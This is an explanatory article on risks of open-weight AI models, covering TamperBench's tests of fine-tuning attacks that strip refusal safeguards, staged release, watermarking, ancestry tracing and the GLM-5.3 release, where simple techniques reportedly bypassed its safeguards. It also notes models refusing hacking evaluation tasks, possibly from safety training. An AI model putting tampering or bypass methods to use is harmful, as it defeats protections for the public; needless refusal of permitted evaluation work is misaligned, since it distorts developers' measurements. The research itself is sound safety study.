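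Meta also noticed that models sometimes described in general terms how to solve a hacking challenge instead of attempting it, perhaps because of their safety training. One of these was gpt-oss-120b, a comparison model that solved none of the hardest challenges in one test. Refusals can therefore distort a marginal-risk comparison by affecting the scores of both the model being assessed and the models it is compared with.

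### A common benchmark

Studies by individual companies are hard to compare because each company chooses its own attacks and measures. Research on defences has the same difficulty, and the agenda lists building common benchmarks as problem 7. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Casper co-wrote, is a large attempt at such a benchmark and first appeared in February 2026.

They tested 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with up to about 8 billion weights. Five were versions of one Llama model to which other researchers had added defences. They applied nine kinds of tampering to every model. Two imitate fine-tuning by a well-meaning user, six train the model towards harmful behaviour, and one disturbs its internal activity as it runs. They ran 40 trials with different settings for each combination of model and tampering, since a defence can look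 strong merely because the tester chose poor settings.

StrongREJECT, an automated grader, was used to measure harmfulness. It gives each answer to a harmful request a score from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and an answer scores near 1 only if it complies, gives specific details and is convincing. A high score doesn't mean the instructions would work.

The team reported the highest harmfulness score from each set of trials, counting only versions that had lost no more than 10% of their score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the search can select a model that has lost much of its general ability. When the team maximized harmfulness alone, one kind of tampering cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A model that damaged may comply with harmful requests but would be much less useful to an attacker.

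Every model's worst-case harmfulness exceeded 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Benign fine-tuning also raised harmfulness, though by less. In a few trials on larger models, harmful fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, so larger size doesn't seem to protect a model.

### Why safety and usefulness must be measured together

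The results for TAR, the defence that trains a model against simulated tampering, would be misleading without a measure of usefulness. The TAR model's worst case was 0.12 lower than that of the same Llama model without a defence, which looks like modest progress on its own. But even before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against about 0.45 for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 percentage points of the drop to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers.

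A model that gets so much wrong will probably also write vaguer and less convincing harmful answers, which lowers its harmfulness score. The improvement of 0.12 may therefore reflect damage to the model more than protection. The 10% limit doesn't detect this damage, because the team measured the loss from each defended model's own starting score. Few developers would accept this much loss of ability for such a small improvement.

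In a second experiment, the team applied seven defences to three models. Two of them, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to below 0.10. Even so, average harmfulness after malicious tampering was still at least 0.70. Four others left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the three models. The seventh, TAR, lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

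Researchers designed several of the defences for weaker threats, so Hossain and colleagues also tried a much gentler form of fine-tuning and searched for the best settings for two defences. With the best settings, Booster cut harmfulness after the gentler fine-tuning from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. Better settings also reduced the loss of general ability in five of six cases. Such defences might therefore help against careless fine-tuning or low-effort misuse. Under full-strength tampering, harmfulness still reached at least 0.82 with every defence and setting.

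These results don't count against data filtering, because the team tested only defences that aim to make a model refuse, not models that lack the dangerous knowledge. Measuring refusals would be a poor way to test those models, since a model can comply readily and still give useless answers. Most of the models in the study are also far smaller than the leading open ones.

### Which changes to test

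Problem 8 is to decide which modifications a worst-case estimate should include. Eight of the nine kinds in *TamperBench* are forms of fine-tuning, but people also prune open models (remove some of the weights), quantize them (store the weights less precisely to save memory), merge them with other models, and train new models on their outputs. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that each of these changes can impair safety, and say that researchers had not yet tested tamper-resistant methods against them adversarially. Some of the changes are routine, so a user who only wants to run a model on a cheaper machine could weaken its safeguards by accident. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) likewise concludes that developers need to test defences against more kinds of change than fine-tuning.

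A worst-case estimate also depends on the assumed attacker. OpenAI assumed a well-funded expert, while Meta assumed a user with no expertise in model development. Two developers who made these different assumptions could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. Reporting results for several levels of skill and spending would be more informative, because it would show how quickly the danger rises with effort. The danger may rise with little effort. Casper and colleagues cite cases in which a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning raised a model's ability well above what was advertised, and say that researchers don't yet understand such gaps well in open models.

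Nobody can test every combination. The main comparison in *TamperBench* used 7,560 trials, all on small models. For the larger models, Hossain and colleagues ran 30 trials per pairing and tried only one or two kinds of tampering. Part of Problem 9 is finding out which tests are redundant, and Casper and colleagues say there is no general understanding of this yet.

In *TamperBench*, average scores for the six kinds of harmful fine-tuning all fell between 0.76 and 0.84, so testing with one or two kinds would probably reveal most of the danger in an undefended model. One kind produced the highest score on 14 of the 21 models, but a tester who used only that kind would have missed the worst case on the other seven. Defended models need wider testing, because a defence that withstands one kind of tampering can fail against another.

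Some of the measurements also overlap. When tampering cut a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%, its scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions fell by as much in 79% to 89% of cases, depending on the test. Other safety tests agreed less closely with StrongREJECT, with correlations from 0.54 to 0.71, so dropping those would be riskier.

Testers can't yet use a model's training to predict how harmful it will be after tampering. Tampered Qwen3 models with post-training were generally less harmful than those without it, but the Llama 3 models showed the opposite pattern. The Llama models refused harmful requests about as often with post-training as without it, so Hossain and colleagues suggest that the post-trained ones were more harmful because they gave better answers.

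### Testing thousands of models

Problem 10 is how to evaluate models at the scale of a hosting platform. Hugging Face hosts a very large number of models, and Casper and colleagues note that such platforms can struggle to find and remove those that break their rules. New models arrive constantly and differ in design, and fine-tuning each one to look for hidden abilities would cost a lot.

A platform could start with quick tests. If someone has removed a model's refusals and uploaded the result, sending it harmful requests should reveal this without testers having to modify it further. The platform could then save more intensive tests for the original models from which many others descend. Quick tests would still miss most backdoors, since testers don't know the triggers. The platform would also need to know which models descend from which, and uploaders don't always disclose that. Casper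 and colleagues therefore suggest combining large-scale evaluation with tools that trace a model's ancestry.

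## Can release be staged, and can released models be traced?

Tests before release can't reveal everything people will do with a model. A developer that remains unsure can widen access in steps and look for problems before publishing the weights. The simplest step is beta testing with a small group, which Casper and colleagues leave out of their agenda because it raises no unsolved technical problem specific to open weights. They examine three techniques that give users a model while the developer keeps something the model needs to run. None of these is an open release, since users can't run the whole model independently, and they treat the techniques only as possible steps before one.

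### Holding back part of a model

In a split deployment, users download some of a model's layers and the developer keeps the rest on its own server. The user's machine runs its layers, sends the output to the server and gets the server's output back. Users can study and modify the layers they hold, but they can't run the model without the server. The developer can therefore monitor use and cut off access if something goes wrong.

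A staged release that withholds some of a model's layers works only while those layers stay secret. An attacker could try to reconstruct them from their inputs and outputs, or train substitute layers to imitate them. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden portion of a small model. Researchers don't yet know how the difficulty of an attack changes with the size of the model or the share of it that the developer hides. They also haven't measured how much the position of the split matters in large language models. Most work on split models had aims other than protecting the developer's layers from users, such as running a large model on a small device or keeping users' inputs private from the developer.

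Speed is another difficulty. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token has to pass through all the layers, so each needs a round trip to the server. If a round trip took 50 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer would take an extra 50 seconds. An ordinary API avoids this because the server produces the entire answer. Image generators that refine a picture over many steps face the same delay. New designs could send fewer or smaller messages, but some overhead will always remain.

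Hardware locking ties a complete model to particular secure chips, which check that the model has permission to run on them. A copy on any other machine won't work. This would limit how far a model could spread, though it wouldn't by itself stop an approved user from misusing it. Software companies already use similar checks. For AI models, the main obstacle is the specialised hardware, which may cost too much for smaller developers. The necessary infrastructure would also be hard to design and maintain because the open-model ecosystem changes constantly.

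Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. In a simple version, adding two encrypted numbers gives the encrypted form of their sum. A developer could publish an encrypted model but remain the only one able to encrypt inputs for it. Users would have to send each input to the developer's API first, and the developer could refuse to encrypt it. But existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, and gpt-oss-120b is more than a thousand times larger. Casper and colleagues expect both hardware locking and homomorphic encryption to be useful in niche applications at best. In 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still described cryptographic and hardware-based methods as undemonstrated at the scale of frontier models.

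A fine-tuning API is a simpler way to preview what people might do with open weights. It lets outsiders train a closed model on their own data while the developer monitors them. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using an API for this purpose would usually accept harmful training data, because the aim is to see realistic misuse. Any such preview can miss malicious users who expect the weights to be released soon, because they can wait for the release.

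### The GLM-5.3 release

Z.ai took a more conventional approach in August 2026. It had added tasks in finding software vulnerabilities to GLM-5.3's post-training, and its documentation page, *GLM-5.3* (2026), reports that the model's hacking ability then grew faster than the company expected. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to develop attacks on real vulnerabilities, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, and the best closed model scored 78.0%. Both GLM models share the same base model, so the whole increase came from post-training. A developer therefore can't assume that an earlier safety assessment still holds just because the base model is unchanged.

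On 14 August Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. In a statement on X, Z.ai presented the release as help for defenders, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". It also acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, who knew of no Chinese developer that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release.

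Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*, 2026). This covers very few companies, and a criminal who downloads the model can ignore the licence.

The delay gave Z.ai a chance to find a serious problem while it could still cancel the release. It is hard to tell what the company learned, because its model card on Hugging Face, also titled *GLM-5.3* (2026), gives many capability scores but no results from the safety evaluation. A month after the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time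 in simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the result is unsurprising because people can easily weaken safeguards in other open models.

Two weeks also gives defenders little time to fix the security flaws such a model can find. OpenAI and Anthropic chose a lasting restriction instead. Both require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting security flaws, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (DeepLearning.AI) notes. A developer can't enforce such a requirement after publishing the weights.

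### Deciding when to stage a release

After the GLM-5.3 release, Concordia AI and Z.ai published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which sorts models into three zones by the risk that remains after safeguards. A developer can fully release a green-zone model if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and maliciously modified versions. A yellow-zone model gets a restricted or staged release, for example to vetted researchers or through an API while the developer decides whether to release the weights. For a red-zone model, the developer suspends or postpones release and evaluates the model again.

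The developer places a model by weighing how and where people will use it, who might cause harm with it, what it can do after modification, and how well society could withstand the harm. An open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because the developer can't screen its users. The framework also takes into account that one skilled team can remove the safeguards for everyone else.

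These considerations are sensible, but they leave the decision largely to the developer's judgement. Under the framework, developers assess the factors together, with no separate test for each, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. The framework is also little help if a developer doesn't recognise a red-zone model until after release, when only hosting platforms and others in the wider ecosystem can respond.

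Staging a yellow-zone release doesn't lower the eventual risk unless something changes before the weights are published. The developer might improve the safeguards, defenders might fix the weaknesses that the model can exploit, or early tests might show that the risk was smaller than feared. The framework presents GLM-5.3 as a practical example of staging, saying that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations. Its account of the release doesn't include the evaluation results, and since Z.ai co-wrote the framework, the company is describing its own conduct.

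### Watermarks

Once the weights are public, a developer has to look for indirect signs of what people are doing with them. For instance, it can watch for abuse of similar closed models or examine modified versions that people upload publicly. Both tasks are easier if investigators can tell which model they are looking at.

One way to identify a model is to build a watermark into it. Some watermarks change how a model picks its words without altering its weights, but a user who runs the model can switch these off. Watermarks in the weights themselves are more durable. The developer can train the model to respond unusually to a secret prompt, or add a faint pattern of noise across the weights and check for it later.

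Ordinary changes to a model can erase these marks. Casper and colleagues cite tests by Gloaguen and colleagues (2025) in which watermarks became undetectable after fine-tuning, merging, pruning or quantization. Those tests covered marks meant to appear in a model's output, so they are less direct evidence about marks detected in the weights. Some weight-based marks have resisted removal well, but they remain vulnerable to distillation and to combinations of changes.

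Watermarks need to survive combinations of modifications because people often fine-tune a model and then quantize it without intending to hide anything. Researchers have no standard benchmark for comparing how well watermarks survive these combinations. A stronger watermark may last longer, but it is also easier to notice and more likely to affect the model's behavior.

### Working out a model's ancestry

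Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 listed 37 quantized versions and three fine-tuned ones in September 2026. These lists depend on what uploaders declare. Heritage inference is meant to identify which models were derived from which by examining the models themselves, even if their makers never added a watermark.

Released models can be traced through their weights because training normally starts from random numbers. Two models that start separately end up with unrelated weights, while a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's. Horwitz and colleagues (2025) used weights alone to reconstruct a family tree of models. Other researchers have developed statistical tests for whether two models have independent origins, and Casper and colleagues say that a single comparison of this kind takes little computation.

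Comparing every pair of models on a large platform takes much more computation, because n models require n(n−1)/2 comparisons. That is 499,500 for 1,000 models, about 50 million for 10,000 and about 500 billion for a million.

Even a small error rate then produces many false matches. Suppose 10,000 models have about 10,000 true parent–child links, and a test finds all of them but also wrongly matches 0.1% of the other pairs. It would report about 50,000 false links, so five in six matches would be wrong. To reduce false matches to about 1% of all reported matches, the test could wrongly match only about two of the other pairs in a million. A stricter threshold would reduce false matches, but the test would usually miss more true links.

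A platform could avoid most of this work by comparing new uploads only with well-known base models. Checking 1,000 uploads against 200 base models takes 200,000 comparisons, while checking them against a million existing models takes a billion. The smaller search could identify the original model but might miss the intermediate version in which somebody removed the safeguards.

Some relationships are hard to detect even between two models. Most existing methods assume that a model has one parent, but people often merge several, and investigators may then want to know how much each contributed. A model distilled from another may have a completely different design, which leaves no matching weights to compare. Casper and colleagues mention a method by Kuditipudi and colleagues (2025) that doesn't need access to the weights and might help here. Tracing is also harder when someone deliberately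 hides a model's origin.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that people can defeat both watermarks and heritage inference with some effort. It still recommends them because they make anonymous misuse harder and can help investigators after an incident. They could also help platforms enforce licences. The framework cites Xu and colleagues (2026) as evidence that use restrictions on an original model don't reliably carry over to re-uploaded, modified versions.

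### Proving how a developer trained a model

A model's ancestry shows where it came from but little about how its developer trained it. Proof-of-training methods are meant to provide that information through a cryptographic record. Some use zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, a developer could prove that it excluded certain documents from the training data without publishing the data.

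Such a proof would be especially useful for data filtering, since outsiders rarely see the training data and have to rely on the developer's description. But it would show only that the developer followed a stated procedure. If the filter missed dangerous documents, a valid proof could still accompany a dangerous model. The proof also wouldn't cover later changes to the model unless the people who made them supplied their own proofs.

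The main barrier to proof of training is the computation required, which Casper and colleagues describe as prohibitive at present for training runs with trillions of data points and billions of weights. Current methods also deal mostly with simple properties, such as whether a dataset contains a particular item, and many safety techniques are harder to state precisely in mathematical terms. Someone would also have to issue, store and check the resulting certificates. Even if researchers solve these problems, Casper and colleagues expect proof of training to have only niche uses in safety.

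### What developers report

Casper and colleagues found tampering tests only for gpt-oss in their survey, which also covered the other four groups of safeguards in their agenda. They used Hugging Face download figures from 15 October 2025 to choose ten organisations that had released language models that year, then read the documentation for each organisation's most popular model.

Six of the ten reports mentioned safety-related data curation. Those for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 gave it one to three sentences, those for gpt-oss, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano and Microsoft's Phi-4 gave it a paragraph, and the one for IBM's Granite 3.3 gave it a section. Some of these passages described safety work in later training, which probably protects less against tampering than filtering the pretraining data does. None of the ten reports mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged deployment or model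 provenance.

The researchers also checked image and video generators that other studies had linked to deepfakes. Their text refers to five models, but their table lists six because it includes Stable Video Diffusion. Only two of the six, FLUX and Wan2.x, had reports that mentioned safety-related data curation, each in three sentences or fewer.

These counts measure disclosure, and the authors warn that a developer that reported no safeguard may still have used one. It may also have had no effective method to use. Several developers released separate filters alongside their models, but the survey didn't count these. Reporting a safeguard also doesn't show that it worked.

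Z.ai's report on GLM-4.5 was one of four in the language-model group that mentioned none of the five safeguards. A year later, the company publicly explained why it was delaying GLM-5.3, a clear change in what it discloses about release decisions. But the GLM-5.3 model card still mentions neither provenance nor tampering tests like those Thinking Machines ran on Inkling.
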